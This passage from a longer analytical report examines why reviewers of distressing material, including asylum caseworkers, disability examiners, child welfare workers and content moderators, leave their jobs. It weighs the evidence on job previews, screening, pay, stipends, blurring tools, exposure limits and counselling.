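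Later events were not a clean test of David's prediction. Parliament passed the bill in July 2023, but the government never brought into force its central duty to remove people, so caseworkers did not face the choice he feared. A new government abandoned the Rwanda plan in July 2024, and attrition was still high over the following year. Objections to the plan therefore can't have been the only important cause, though damage to morale might well outlast the policy that caused it.

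*An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the latest inspection report, includes a July 2025 survey of caseworkers. Of the 252 who answered these questions, 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level, and only 26% said they regularly met them. Forty-one percent wanted to leave as soon as possible and another 29% within a year, for reasons that included low morale, poor mental health, stress and exhaustion. Only about one in eight caseworkers took part, and their answers do not show how many actually left.

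The survey also shows why workload is hard to separate from moral strain. The Home Office had introduced a two-hour format for asylum interviews in 2023, with limited scope to extend it, and 77% of respondents disagreed that two hours allowed a thorough interview. Inspectors found cases in which caseworkers had asked applicants to limit their answers and failed to explore important facts. A time limit like this adds to the workload of a caseworker who cares about reaching the right decision, and it stops her from doing what she thinks is right. Longer interviews might reduce both burnout and moral distress, even if asylum law stayed the same.

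### Attrition after the allowance

The Home Office introduced a recruitment and retention allowance for caseworkers in 2022. Attrition fell sharply in its first year, but later figures conflict.

| Period | Tuckett | Home Office letters |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, around the introduction of the allowance | 45.5% | 39.1% (September) |
| About a year later | 26.2% | 30.3% (October 2023) |
| By April 2024 | 32.8% | not given |
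| April 2024 to May 2025 | 42.2% | not given |
| Year to December 2025 | not given | 22% |

The 42.2% may be too high. Tuckett calls it an annual rate, but April 2024 to May 2025 is 14 months if both months count in full. Spreading the 882 departures evenly would lower the rate to about 36% a year. Even so, 22% for the year to December 2025 is surprisingly low, because that year overlaps the earlier period by five months. The Home Office may be counting different staff or a different kind of departure. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Second Permanent Secretary at the Home Office* (2026) quotes the department as calling 22% the lowest rate since 2020/21, while the summary of the other letter gives the year as 2018/19.

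Changes in hiring could have produced much of this pattern even if the allowance had no effect. The Home Office recruited over 800 caseworkers between January and September 2023. According to Tuckett, people typically left the role after about 11 months. New recruits add to the headcount before many of them have had time to leave, which lowers the attrition rate at first. Many then leave about a year later, which fits the rise in Tuckett's figures during 2024.

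When hiring slows after a surge, overall attrition falls because recruits make up a smaller share of staff. Caseworker numbers fell from the equivalent of 2,455 full-time staff in July 2024 to 2,113 in September 2025, according to a ministerial answer to Parliament (Norris, 2025). In the invented team with 46% attrition and faster exits among recruits, if recruits fell from 46% of staff to 20%, the overall rate would drop to about 34% without anyone becoming more inclined to stay. Some of the latest improvement could therefore be temporary.

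The timing of the payments may also limit the allowance's effect on retention. The Home Office's *We're recruiting Asylum Decision Makers across the UK* (2025) offered 300 new caseworkers £30,000 a year, with additional allowances after 12 and 24 months. If earlier recruits had similar terms, the typical leaver left a month before the first payment, so the prospect of receiving it was not enough to keep them. The allowances might still persuade people who complete their first year to stay longer.

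A record of when and why people left would help settle the question. In June 2025 an MP asked how many caseworkers had left after three, six and nine months. Eagle replied in *Home Office* (2025) that the department's published turnover figures did not break departures down by task. Tuckett found no detailed exit interviews, so inspectors couldn't establish why people left or whether the allowance was worth its cost.

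### What turnover does to decisions

Lost experience plausibly makes decisions worse, but British asylum data don't show a simple relationship. Home Office assessors check a sample of decisions, and the department wants at least 75% of them to be satisfactory, meaning that they contain only minor errors. In 2019 and 2020, caseworkers sometimes met that target. In the year to March 2024 the figure was 45%, by the inspectors' calculation. It then rose to 51% the next year and 54% in the year to October 2025, although attrition had increased again for at least part of that time. (Home Office analysts put the latest figure at 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two.)

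One possible reason is that some of the leavers were unsuited to the work. The Home Office had not tested the 2023 recruits for skills such as analysing evidence, and according to Eagle's answer, initial training had been shortened from nine weeks to about three. Tuckett found 311 caseworkers on performance plans, most of them from these hurried recruitment drives. The National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025), which Tuckett cites, also attributed poorer decisions to relaxed recruitment standards. If the weakest recruits leave first, departures can raise average quality for a while. A quality improvement plan introduced in March 2025 could also have contributed.

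Inexperience still seems to have caused problems. Some recruits had mentors who were also new to the job, and 44% of survey respondents had received no mentoring at all. Between October 2024 and June 2025, nearly 18% of completed interviews required another interview, compared with 2.1% at the time of the 2021 inspection. But the earlier interviews had no time limit, so the increase can't all be attributed to inexperience.

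The best-known study of what happens when a case passes to a new worker is a 2005 review of private child welfare agencies in Milwaukee by Connie Flower, Jess McDonald and Michael Sumski. It covered children who had left foster care for a permanent home, for example by returning to their parents or being adopted. People often cite it as showing that 74.5% of children with one caseworker found a permanent home, compared with 17.5% of those with two and almost none of those with six or seven.

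That reading is probably wrong. The percentages for the different numbers of caseworkers add up to almost exactly 100, which suggests that they cover only the children who found a permanent home, about three-quarters of whom had had only one caseworker. To compare success rates, we would also need to know how many children with one caseworker, and how many with several, did not find a permanent home.

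Even a correct comparison of success rates would be skewed by time in care, because a child who goes home after six months has had little time to lose a caseworker. If caseworkers leave at a steady 46% a year, a child has a 73% chance of keeping the same one for six months but a 29% chance over two years. Difficult cases take longer, so those children would have more caseworkers on average even if the changes did no harm. The changes probably do cause harm, because a new caseworker has to learn the family's history and may need to postpone a decision, but these figures can't measure it.

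A 2013 study of New York City schools by Matthew Ronfeldt, Susanna Loeb and James Wyckoff had a better design, although it measured test scores rather than decisions about individuals. It compared pupils in the same school, or in the same grade over several years, when different shares of the teachers had left. Pupils did worse in mathematics and English when turnover was higher, and even those whose own teachers had stayed seemed to be harmed. Similarly, a claimant at a disability agency might wait longer because the experienced examiner handling her case has to spend part of the week training recruits.

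## Recruitment and selection

An employer that loses a fifth or more of its reviewers every year has to recruit constantly, which gives recruiters a reason to make the job sound better than it is. Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed 15 African moderators, who recalled job descriptions that hid the disturbing tasks, sometimes behind terms like "customer service" and "translation". Nedum (a pseudonym), a former TikTok moderator, said he and his colleagues signed their contracts without knowing what the work was and found out on the first day of training.

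Training did not always correct the impression. Zeyneb, another former TikTok moderator, recalled simple training videos with no violence. If nobody tells trainees about the worst material during training, they miss their last chance to withdraw before they have to watch it. There is still a case for starting gently, because trainees have to learn the rules before they can apply them to a clip of a man beating a boy.

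By then, many recruits had already moved abroad for the job, on work permits that were much shorter than their contracts. The employers were supposed to arrange longer permits after background checks and training, but the longer permits were still pending when the original ones expired. A recruit without valid papers cannot easily look for another job nearby.

Applicants for most jobs can ask someone who has done the work. Moderators, however, had to sign non-disclosure agreements that barred them from discussing the content, the client or even the location of the office, which also kept later applicants from learning about the job from them. The researchers chose the 15 interviewees partly for their detailed survey answers, so we can't infer from the interviews how often recruiters mislead people.

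### Realistic job previews

The obvious remedy is a realistic job preview, in which the employer frankly describes a job's bad sides before an applicant accepts the offer. *Too Legit to Quit?* (Solove, 2015) describes a model by the psychologist John Wanous in which previews reduce turnover in four ways. Some applicants realise that the job would not suit them and drop out (self-selection). Others join with lower expectations and are less disappointed. Recruits can think ahead about how to cope with the hard parts. They may also trust an employer that was honest with them, and feel more committed to a job they chose knowing the facts.

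In 1956 Joseph Weitz reported that insurance agents who had received a frank booklet had 30% less turnover in their first six months than agents who had received the usual one. Four meta-analyses show that later studies found much smaller effects on average. One of them, *Effects of realistic job previews on multiple organizational outcomes* (Phillips, 1998), covered 40 studies. The table gives the correlations as Solove reports them. Negative figures mean that previews were associated with lower turnover or lower expectations.

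| Meta-analysis | Voluntary turnover | All turnover | Initial expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| McEvoy and Cascio, 1985 | not separated | −0.09 | not examined |
| Premack and Wanous, 1985 | not separated | −0.06 | −0.17 |
| Phillips, 1998 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.18 |
| Earnest, Allen and Landis, 2011 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.12 |

Suppose an employer gives a preview to half of its recruits, and 40% of all recruits leave in the first year. A correlation of −0.07 means that about 37% of those who received a preview leave, compared with 43% of the others. At −0.04, the figures are 38% and 42%. These percentages are rough because the meta-analyses adjusted their correlations for statistical artefacts.

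Researchers looking at nearly the same numbers disagreed about whether previews were worthwhile. McEvoy and Cascio thought employers had better ways to reduce turnover, while Premack and Wanous thought a small effect justified previews because they cost so little. For review teams, the second view seems right because a new disability examiner takes about two years to become fully productive. Keeping even four more recruits out of 100 would save enough to pay for many previews.

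A single employer would struggle to detect an effect this small, because an experiment needs about 1,600 recruits to have an 80% chance of finding a correlation of −0.07. Black (1988), in *The Effects of Realistic Job Previews on Turnover*, followed 96 new stock clerks at a defence plant for a year and found no significant reduction in resignations, but with so few recruits this is little evidence either way. Solove's own trial is more disappointing because she designed its preview more carefully, having argued that earlier researchers underestimated previews by testing vague or badly timed ones. Turnover at the call centre where she tested it moved in the direction she had predicted, but the change was not statistically significant, and the preview did not change the reasons people gave for leaving.

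It isn't clear that previews work by putting off unsuitable applicants. Premack and Wanous, and later Earnest and colleagues, found more self-selection among people who received a preview. At Black's plant, 18% of applicants dropped out after the preview, though some people drop out of any hiring process. But Phillips found that previews were associated with fewer applicants dropping out, not more, perhaps because some applicants liked being told the truth.

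The evidence on timing conflicts too. Phillips found that previews worked better just before hiring than after it, whereas Earnest and colleagues found them slightly more effective after hiring. If Earnest and colleagues are right, self-selection cannot be the main explanation, because people hired before they see a preview have already accepted the job. According to QIC-WD's *Realistic Job Previews*, a summary from a US research centre on the child welfare workforce, the latest meta-analysis suggests that previews work instead by making the employer seem honest, which leads recruits to infer that it cares about them.

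QIC-WD also warns that previews make an employer less attractive, and suggests giving them after hiring when applicants are scarce. This would be bad advice for moderators, though it may be reasonable for a call centre. A recruit who learns about the abuse videos after signing a contract and moving to Nairobi is in much the same position as Nedum. Ronald Buckley and colleagues argued in 1997 that employers owe applicants realistic information even if it has little effect on turnover. When the work could make someone ill, that duty is a better reason for a preview than a small gain in retention.

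Solove lists five qualities of a sound job preview, which James Breaugh and Robert Billings proposed in 1988. The information should be accurate, specific to the job, broad in scope, credible, and important enough to affect the applicant's decision. A moderation company could meet these standards by telling applicants which kinds of material they would review, how many clips they would review in an hour, whether they could skip any, and what they would earn. Applicants are more likely to believe a current moderator than a recruiter, but the company would have to exempt conversations between moderators and applicants from its non-disclosure agreement. A spoken description would be safer than sample footage, which would expose even applicants who are not hired to the material.

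The meta-analytic figures probably won't apply exactly to reviewers of violent material, because the studies covered workers such as store clerks and insurance agents. Job previews might have a larger effect when the hidden part of a job is worse, but a smaller one when applicants have no other job options.

### Screening for resilience or past trauma

Abdelkadir and colleagues also criticise recruiters for not assessing applicants' mental health, and describe people with previous trauma as unsuitable for disturbing content. But Mahdi, the moderator they quote in support, thought the job was fine for people who had received a clear explanation. His concern was that someone with existing mental health problems might join without knowing what it involved. This supports letting applicants make an informed decision, rather than letting employers reject them.

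Past trauma predicts PTSD, but weakly. In a 2000 meta-analysis of adults who had been through a traumatic event, Chris Brewin, Bernice Andrews and John Valentine found that PTSD had a correlation of 0.12 with earlier trauma, 0.11 with a psychiatric history and 0.40 with a lack of social support. Part of that last correlation may exist because people with PTSD often withdraw from friends, but an employer can at least improve support. The studies covered events such as combat and assault, so applying their results to moderators is an extrapolation.

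Results from military screening have not been encouraging either. Roberto Rona and colleagues (2006) followed British service personnel who had completed mental health questionnaires before the Iraq war. They concluded that screening for common mental disorders would not have reduced later illness or predicted PTSD.

Even a fairly good test would reject many people who would have coped. If 40 of 200 applicants would develop severe symptoms in the job, such a test might flag 24 of them, but also 40 of the 160 who would have stayed well.

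| | Would become ill | Would stay well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 24 | 40 | 64 |
| Hired | 16 | 120 | 136 |

Illness among those hired falls from 20% to 12%, but most of the rejected applicants lose a job they could have done safely. The hypothetical test, whose correlation with later illness is 0.30, is also a much better predictor than a question about past trauma. If the employer rejected 64 people using a predictor with a correlation of 0.12, about 17 of them would have become ill in the job, compared with about 13 if it rejected 64 people at random.

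The people wrongly excluded would include many with relevant experience. A former refugee may understand an asylum claim better than her colleagues, and a survivor of abuse may notice signs in a video that others miss. Applicants who need the money also have a reason to hide their symptoms, so a questionnaire may mainly exclude those who answer honestly. A company that claims to have hired resilient people can also more easily blame a moderator's illness on her own weakness instead of looking at her workload.

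Disability law limits such screening. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act bars an employer from asking about an applicant's disabilities or requiring a medical examination before making a job offer. A recruiter may ask whether an applicant can do the tasks, such as watching violent footage for several hours a day, but not whether she has had PTSD or takes antidepressants. An employer can't avoid the rule by calling something a resilience test if it can reveal a mental disorder. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a personality test was a medical examination because clinicians also used it to diagnose mental illness, although the company said it was only measuring personality traits.

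After making an offer, a US employer can require a medical examination if it requires one of everyone entering the same job. If it then withdraws the offer because of a disability, it must show that its reason is job-related and consistent with business necessity. In *Chevron v. Echazabal* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer may refuse to hire someone whose own health the job would endanger. But the employer must assess the person individually, using good medical evidence, and consider whether a reasonable adjustment would remove the danger. For a moderator with a history of childhood abuse, the adjustment might be a queue without that material. A low score on a general questionnaire would be a poor reason to reject her. Britain's Equality Act 2010 also restricts health questions before an offer, with exceptions for questions about tasks intrinsic to the job.

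An employer could avoid most of these problems by giving applicants, along with the preview, a private checklist to fill in and keep. Applicants who recognise themselves in the warning signs can then withdraw, ask for a different queue or talk to their doctor, without disclosing their medical history to the employer.

### Extra pay

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that wages vary with how hard, dirty or dishonourable the work is. Economists call the extra pay for unpleasant work a compensating differential. If people find moderation worse than answering customers' calls, a company that offers the same wage for both will run short of moderators and have to raise their pay. Economists have found such premiums fairly consistently for the risk of death at work, but the evidence for other unpleasant conditions is mixed.

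The theory assumes that applicants know what the job involves and have an alternative. Someone who thinks she is applying for a customer service job will accept a customer service wage, so a misleading advert lets the employer avoid paying the premium. When both assumptions hold, the premium sorts applicants by how much the work bothers them. Suppose a call centre pays $500 a month and a moderation company pays $600. A woman who would give up $60 a month to avoid the videos gains by becoming a moderator, while a woman who would give up $200 stays at the call centre.

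Now suppose neither can get the call centre job, and casual work pays $200. Both take the moderation job, including the woman who will find it very hard to bear. She would have taken it at $500 too, because she has no better alternative, so removing the premium would only make her $100 a month poorer. Cases like hers are the basis of a common objection to hazard pay, that it draws in people who cannot afford to leave, but in this example the premium did not change her decision.

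The objection is stronger if a large payment makes people overlook the danger. Scott Halpern and colleagues tested a related worry in 2004 by asking patients about hypothetical drug trials with different risks and payments. Higher payments made people more willing to take part, but didn't make them noticeably less sensitive to risk. Hypothetical trials differ greatly from a year of moderation work, but the result gives some reason to doubt that fair pay impairs people's judgement.

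The form of pay also affects how easily a moderator can leave. Regular wages let her save enough to go, whereas a bonus that she forfeits by resigning early makes leaving more expensive. For recruits who have moved abroad, an employer could guarantee the fare home whenever they choose to go. Recruiters had promised the African moderators salaries that would cover their living costs, but the actual pay did not. One interviewee recalled a company head telling staff that if they didn't like the salary, they could find another job. Former moderators said that other employers saw little value in their experience, so a fair premium would also have to account for the harm to their later careers.

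### Stop-start hiring

An agency that can recruit only in bursts will hire badly, even with an honest advert and decent pay. US state disability agencies have this problem because SSA, the federal agency that pays for their examiners, also decides when they may hire. When Congress has passed only a temporary budget, SSA may change hiring plans it has approved or stop recruitment altogether. The Social Security Advisory Board explains that these freezes apply even when a state agency has unspent federal money for the posts.

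When a hiring freeze ends, recruitment is delayed while state personnel departments prepare and publish the adverts. If approval comes late in the fiscal year, the agency has to rush to fill its posts before the funds expire. Agency directors told the Board that the personal skills examiners need are hard to find among applicants, and that recruiting is easier when positions stay open longer.

Training recruits in large groups also takes a larger number of experienced staff away from casework. For example, an agency might have 100 examiners, lose 19% a year and need one experienced teacher for every three trainees. If it replaces leavers annually, it hires 19 recruits and assigns about six of its 81 remaining examiners to teach them, which leaves 75 to work on claims. If a hiring freeze stops it from replacing the first year's leavers, only about 66 of the original examiners remain at the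 end of the second year. The agency then has to train 34 recruits at once, which leaves 54 experienced examiners to work on claims. That is 28% fewer than with annual hiring, although the attrition rate and total headcount are the same.

SSA can send claims to federal processing units to relieve the state agencies. These units handled less than 1% of disability claims between 2012 and 2015 and 4.8% of those received in 2025 up to August. Some directors complained that the federal staff needed a lot of training and supervision from the states, which would add to the burden on experienced examiners.

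The Board recommends letting agencies fill posts within budgets that SSA has already approved, and including the agencies in SSA's workforce planning. It accepts that SSA must not spend more than Congress allows, which is the best argument for central control. The Board relies largely on directors' reports and the number of examiners in training, and it does not compare agencies that faced freezes with similar ones that did not. Still, a freeze that leaves approved money unspent seems to benefit no one.

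### Stipends that require a period of service

US child welfare agencies also recruit students before they graduate. Under Title IV-E of the Social Security Act, the federal government helps states pay for social work degrees, and the students agree to work for a public child welfare agency afterwards. According to the University of Houston (2024), full-time master's students in California could receive $18,500 a year for up to two years and then owed 24 months of service. The University of Houston (2023) reports that Colorado required a year as a caseworker.

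These graduates at least know what they have agreed to. MSU Denver's *IV-E Child Welfare Stipend Program 2018 Study* (2021) surveyed Colorado graduates, with a 48% response rate, and 94% of respondents said the service period was what they had expected. They had also done field placements, which are a much longer and more realistic preview of the job than any booklet.

Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Title IV-E University-Agency Partnership Stipend Programs* (2025), a federal briefing, claims that stipends have been shown to improve recruitment and retention. *Moderating Effect of Title IV-E Training on Public Child Welfare Turnover* calls the retention evidence limited and "far from definitive". This caution is justified because many graduates stay at first only to meet the work obligation attached to their stipend.

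Suppose that 5% of stipend graduates leave in each of the two years of service they owe, 40% leave in the third year, and 20% leave in the fourth. Other recruits leave at a rate of 20% a year.

| | Stipend graduates | Other recruits |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 |
| After one year | 95 | 80 |
| After two years, when the obligation ends | 90 | 64 |
| After three years | 54 | 51 |
| After four years | 43 | 41 |

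A study of these invented workers would find a huge benefit after two years but almost none after four. The stipend could still be worthwhile, because the agency gets much more work from the graduates in the first two years and more of them become experienced enough to train others. But it would be wrong to conclude that the programme had made people want to stay.

Dickinson and Perry (2001), in *Factors Influencing the Retention of Specially Educated Public Child Welfare Workers*, surveyed 368 California graduates three to six months after their required service ended and found that 78% still worked in public child welfare. Another 27 worked elsewhere, and the researchers could not find the remaining 54. If all 54 had moved to other public child welfare agencies, the retention rate would be 93%.

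That result is less impressive than it sounds because these graduates had been free to leave for only a few months, and the study excluded anyone who had not completed the required service. Of the 235 who answered the questionnaire, 27 had left and another 65 planned to leave or thought it likely within the next year. Together they made up 39% of respondents, though some of those 65 will have stayed.

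Finding out whether stipend graduates stay longer requires comparing them with other recruits, and few studies do so. IASWR's *Professional Education for Child Welfare Practice*, a 2005 review from a social work research institute, found seven retention studies of stipend programmes, only two of which compared graduates with the wider workforce. One of these followed 266 recruits in California. Stipend graduates stayed longer, but the difference narrowly missed conventional statistical significance. Their time in the job included their required service, so even a clear difference would not have shown that they stayed longer by choice.

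The other comparison followed 841 recruits in Oklahoma, and IASWR lists stipend training among the factors that influenced retention there. An earlier Oklahoma study, which Dickinson and Perry cite, found that participants stayed no longer than other workers. The programmes also recruit people already committed to child welfare, and many participants had worked for the agency before. Such people might have stayed longer than other workers even without a stipend. A better test would be to offer places by lottery to equally qualified applicants and count how many stayed a year or two after the obligation ended.

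Graduates leave the work for the usual reasons, whatever drew them to it. The Californians who had left or expected to leave rated burnout as the most important reason, followed by dissatisfaction with the job or work environment. They earned about $2,800 a year less than those who planned to stay, and they rated their supervisors lower for competence and support. Surprisingly, they had smaller caseloads, averaging 34 cases compared with 39. People who cope well may take on more cases, or the smaller caseloads may have contained harder ones.

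## Measures to keep reviewers

Employers can do a lot about burnout and job dissatisfaction after hiring. They can change the material reviewers see, the way work is divided, the support on offer and the terms of employment. Researchers have mostly tested changes to the material, probably because blurring a picture is much easier than reorganising a company. Their experiments measured how people felt, so they are weak evidence about whether reviewers stay.

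### What reviewers see

The best way to protect reviewers from disturbing videos is to spare them from watching. Microsoft's PhotoDNA stores digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, and a group founded by Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube shares a similar database of extremist material. Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* that software can use these records to remove files that are uploaded again, without another moderator having to see them. But people alter files to avoid an exact match, and new material still needs a human decision.

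The usual approach to new material is to make it less vivid. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tested greyscale and blurring with Google's own reviewers as they worked through live queues, and measured their mood before and after (*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, 2019). Reviewers could switch an image back to colour, or remove the blur by hovering over it. According to the summary in Das, Dang and Lease's *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020), blurring irritated reviewers, while greyscale improved their positive feelings and still allowed them to identify the most violent and extreme images.

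Reviewers making real decisions are much better subjects than volunteers. But comparing their mood before and after a change doesn't show that the benefit would last once the change was no longer new.

Das and colleagues ran a larger comparison of blurring with crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker sorted nine images: three sexual, three violent and three harmless. Some workers saw the originals, and some saw blurred versions they could not change. The others started with a strong blur and could reduce it with a slider, clear small areas permanently by clicking, or clear them temporarily by hovering.

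| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur | Would feel emotionally drained | Would feel burned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% | 40% |
| Fixed medium blur | −11.5 points | 30% | 32% |
| Fixed strong blur | −26.9 points | 19% | 16% |
| Slider | −4.5 points | 36% | 36% |
| Click to clear | −1.6 points | 51% | 46% |
| Hover to clear | +0.4 points | 18% | 21% |

A strong fixed blur made the work seem less exhausting but also made it impossible to do well. Letting reviewers remove the blur by hovering seemed to offer the same relief without the loss of accuracy, and Das and colleagues recommend it. Having them click to remove it looked worse than no blur at all, perhaps because clicking took so much effort.

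The evidence for hovering is weaker than the table suggests. The task took about 14 minutes, after which workers predicted how exhausted they would feel if it were their job. The percentages are also consistent with groups of only 30 to 38 people, in which 12 people expected to feel drained without a blur and 7 with hovering. The difference in average exhaustion was statistically significant, but the differences in comfort and in the balance of good and bad feelings were not. Das and colleagues also chose clear-cut images, whereas a moderator with a borderline case may have to unblur the whole image and zoom in.

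Blurring and greyscale were less effective with video. In *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested six techniques on 280 crowd workers who watched car-crash videos. Negative emotions rose significantly with blurring, greyscale and two kinds of motivational message. They did not rise significantly when a filter made the video look like a cartoon, or when pleasant videos appeared between the crash videos.

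This doesn't establish that the cartoon filter worked better than greyscale. If negative emotion rose by 2 points with greyscale and 1.5 with the filter, only the first rise could be statistically significant, even if the half-point gap between them was due to chance. In a separate study, seven people who tried all the techniques preferred the pleasant videos and the cartoon filter, but said that the videos slowed them down and the filter made them less accurate.

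Pleasant pictures may also do less for people who have moderated for years. *Awe versus Aww* tested whether pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks would help more than 300 experienced moderators as they judged 200 invented posts. The researchers concluded that accumulated negative emotion probably cancelled out most of the benefit. The longer someone had been a moderator, the worse the experience was.

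Text is harder to soften, because the harm lies in its meaning. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that hid which group a hateful comment targeted and rewrote the offensive words. Eighty participants reviewed 100 Korean comments for a fictional news site. The tool did not reduce fatigue or negative emotion, but with four groups of about 20, the experiment could reliably detect only large benefits. Some participants said in interviews that the tool gave them time to prepare. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group, but participants rated the modified comments as less hateful, which could be a problem if a platform's penalties depend on severity.

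Some moderators find their own ways to dull the material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) cites a finding that they shrink images and mute videos, because sound makes the effect much worse. The claim about sound is plausible, but it rests on testimony rather than an experiment. Muting can also hide evidence. A moderator deciding whether a clip of a man beating a boy celebrates abuse or exposes it may need to know what the person filming said. An automatic transcript could often provide those words without the screams.

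### Exposure limits and rotation

An exposure limit does little unless the employer also cuts the quota. Moderators who had to review 900 videos a day at about 15 seconds each were watching for 3.75 hours. With a two-hour limit and the same quota, they would have eight seconds per video. Rushing is a real risk, since Abdelkadir and colleagues cite accounts of African moderators working at twice the normal speed to get through their videos.

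The remaining items then go to other people. Suppose a team of 25 receives 50 hours of distressing material a week. The manager could give five people two hours each working day, or all 25 people two hours on one day each week. If distress rises in proportion to hours, both plans cause the same total distress, and the second only spreads it across more people.

The survey by Spence and DeMarco suggests that the second plan might be much better. Respondents with daily exposure had distress scores 4.7 points higher than those with rare exposure, while those with weekly or monthly exposure scored only 0.2 points higher. Based on those figures, the first plan would add about 23 points of distress across the team and the second about 5.

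This calculation could easily be wrong. The survey asked how often moderators saw distressing material, not for how many hours, and people who saw it weekly may have seen much less of it. The confidence interval for the 4.7 points ran from about 1 to 8. The second plan also exposes 20 people who would otherwise have seen nothing, and some of them may have taken the job on that understanding. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) notes that few studies have followed exposed moderators over time. An employer could compare the two plans by trying them in similar teams and recording who was still there a year later.

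Rotating moderators between queues has a similar aim, but a milder queue may not give them enough relief. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) studied staff at the outsourcing company TaskUs and found that teams assigned to less severe content still sometimes saw plainly harmful material. Rotation also reduces accuracy, since a moderator who moves from child abuse to election misinformation has to learn a new set of rules.

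A permanent transfer is a stronger form of rotation, and refusing one can be dangerous. Steiger and colleagues mention a moderator in the documentary *The Cleaners* who died by suicide after the employer had repeatedly refused a transfer. One case cannot show what caused the death, but it is a reason why transfer requests should go to someone who can grant them quickly, and not only to the manager whose queue would lose a worker.

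### Skipping or handing over a case

Many moderators have no right to decline a case. According to Abdelkadir and colleagues, African moderators have to decide every item they receive, however graphic.

There is a theoretical reason to expect that a right to skip material will help reviewers. Steiger and colleagues draw on the demand-control model, in which a job is most stressful when it combines heavy demands with little control. Das and colleagues add that knowing they have control can reduce reviewers' emotional effort, even if they don't use it. A moderator who knows she can skip a clip that resembles something from her own childhood may find the whole queue easier to face, even if she skips only one clip a month.

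However, colleagues have to review the cases that a reviewer skips. Ten moderators who share 100 severe clips a day equally would review ten each. If three of them start skipping all the severe clips, the other seven would get about 14 each. If that is too much for two of the seven and they start skipping too, the last five would get 20 each. The San Francisco asylum office faced this problem when it had more interviews than volunteers.

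Employers can limit the damage to colleagues by sending skipped cases to people who have agreed to take them, counting a severe case as several ordinary ones towards the quota, and applying the exposure limit to the recipients as well. Recipients also need the right to decline, so a senior member of staff must take any case that everyone else declines. Managers learn something useful about the queue if they regularly end up reviewing one type of material because so many people skip it.

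The timing of the choice matters too, because if a moderator hands over a video halfway through, two people have been exposed to it. A short description or a blurred still would let her decline before she presses play. If she has already watched part of it, she could pass on her notes and the times of the relevant moments so that her colleague can skip the rest. Urgent cases need a different rule, because a child in danger cannot wait while moderators decide whether to watch. In those cases, the moderator could escalate immediately, before finishing the review.

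An employer can easily undermine all of these measures by scoring moderators on speed. If a skipped clip counts as unfinished work, the moderators who most need the money will be the least likely to use their right to skip.

### Counselling, peer support and supervision

Counselling helps many people who use it at work. Steiger and colleagues cite a review by McLeod in which about 80% of employees were satisfied with workplace counselling, and counselling was associated with fewer symptoms and less stress. It is less clear whether moderators benefit in the same way. An earlier survey by Spence and colleagues found no significant link between using wellbeing services and better mental health. However, people usually seek help when they already feel worse than their colleagues, which could hide a benefit.

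In the later survey by Spence and DeMarco, about 69% of moderators had used their company's wellbeing service at least occasionally. About 31% had at least some concern about confidentiality, and 18% thought the professionals did not understand the pressure of the job. Steiger and colleagues cite news reports alleging that counsellors were pressured to reveal what moderators had told them. A single confirmed case could deter a whole team from using the service, so counsellors should not report to the managers who set the quotas.

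Abdelkadir and colleagues quote a more encouraging figure from the same survey, in which 60.6% said the wellbeing service made them feel valued or heard. Yet the African moderators they interviewed described corporate wellness programmes as ineffective and inadequate. These findings can both be true, because the survey covered one company, where distress was much lower, while the problems raised in the interviews included expired work permits and poor pay. Moderators can also feel heard without feeling well, because even a sympathetic counsellor cannot renew the work permit of someone who fears deportation.

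Even good support services are of little use to reviewers who cannot leave their desks. In Oman Observer's *Big Tech moderators unite to fight trauma* (2025), Berfin Sirin Tunc, a TikTok moderator employed by Telus in Türkiye, said that moderators had "wellness break" minutes, but a team leader would ask where they were and tell them the queue was growing. Telus and Meta, another of its clients, replied that employees' wellbeing was a top priority and that employees should have access to healthcare support at any hour.

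Members of a peer group do not have to explain the job to each other. Such groups may be especially valuable to moderators whose non-disclosure agreements stop them from talking to their families about their work. In the best-known trial of organised peer support, Neil Greenberg and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 12 Royal Navy warships either to train some of the crew to support shipmates after traumatic events or to carry on as usual. They found no significant improvement in psychological health and no harm. Crews on ordinary deployments may have had few traumatic events to talk about, so the trial does not show whether a peer group would help people who see abuse every day.

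Employers should be careful about making people relive what they saw. In 2002 Suzanna Rose and colleagues reviewed trials of single-session debriefing, in which a counsellor talks someone through a traumatic event soon after it happens. Debriefing did not prevent PTSD, and in one trial those who received it were more likely to have PTSD a year later. The trials mostly involved people who had been directly hurt or threatened, but the results are a good reason not to make moderators attend a session after each disturbing clip.

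Clinical supervision, which is common in social work and therapy, is a regular conversation with an experienced practitioner about difficult cases and their effect on the worker. In 2009 Michàlle Mor Barak and colleagues pooled 27 studies of supervision in child welfare, social work and mental health. Workers who got practical help and emotional support from their supervisors generally did better on measures such as job satisfaction and stress. Most such studies survey people only once, though, so the results may partly reflect workers who already plan to leave judging their supervisors harshly. A moderation company would also have to separate this role from that of the team leader, because few people will admit to having nightmares to the person who scores their accuracy.

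### The TaskUs study

The longest study of a support programme for moderators comes from TaskUs, a company that runs one. Savio and colleagues studied 311 of its full-time moderators, most of them in Southeast Asia, who had been offered a resilience programme. Counsellors and coaches ran the sessions during paid working hours, and attendance was 80–90%. Participants practised calming techniques, did role plays and worked on changing how they spoke to themselves.

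The researchers used four surveys over 18 months, from May 2022 to November 2023, but did not follow anyone for the full period. They grouped the answers by how long each person had worked there. The last group averaged 13.6 months and included answers from only 131 of the 311 people.

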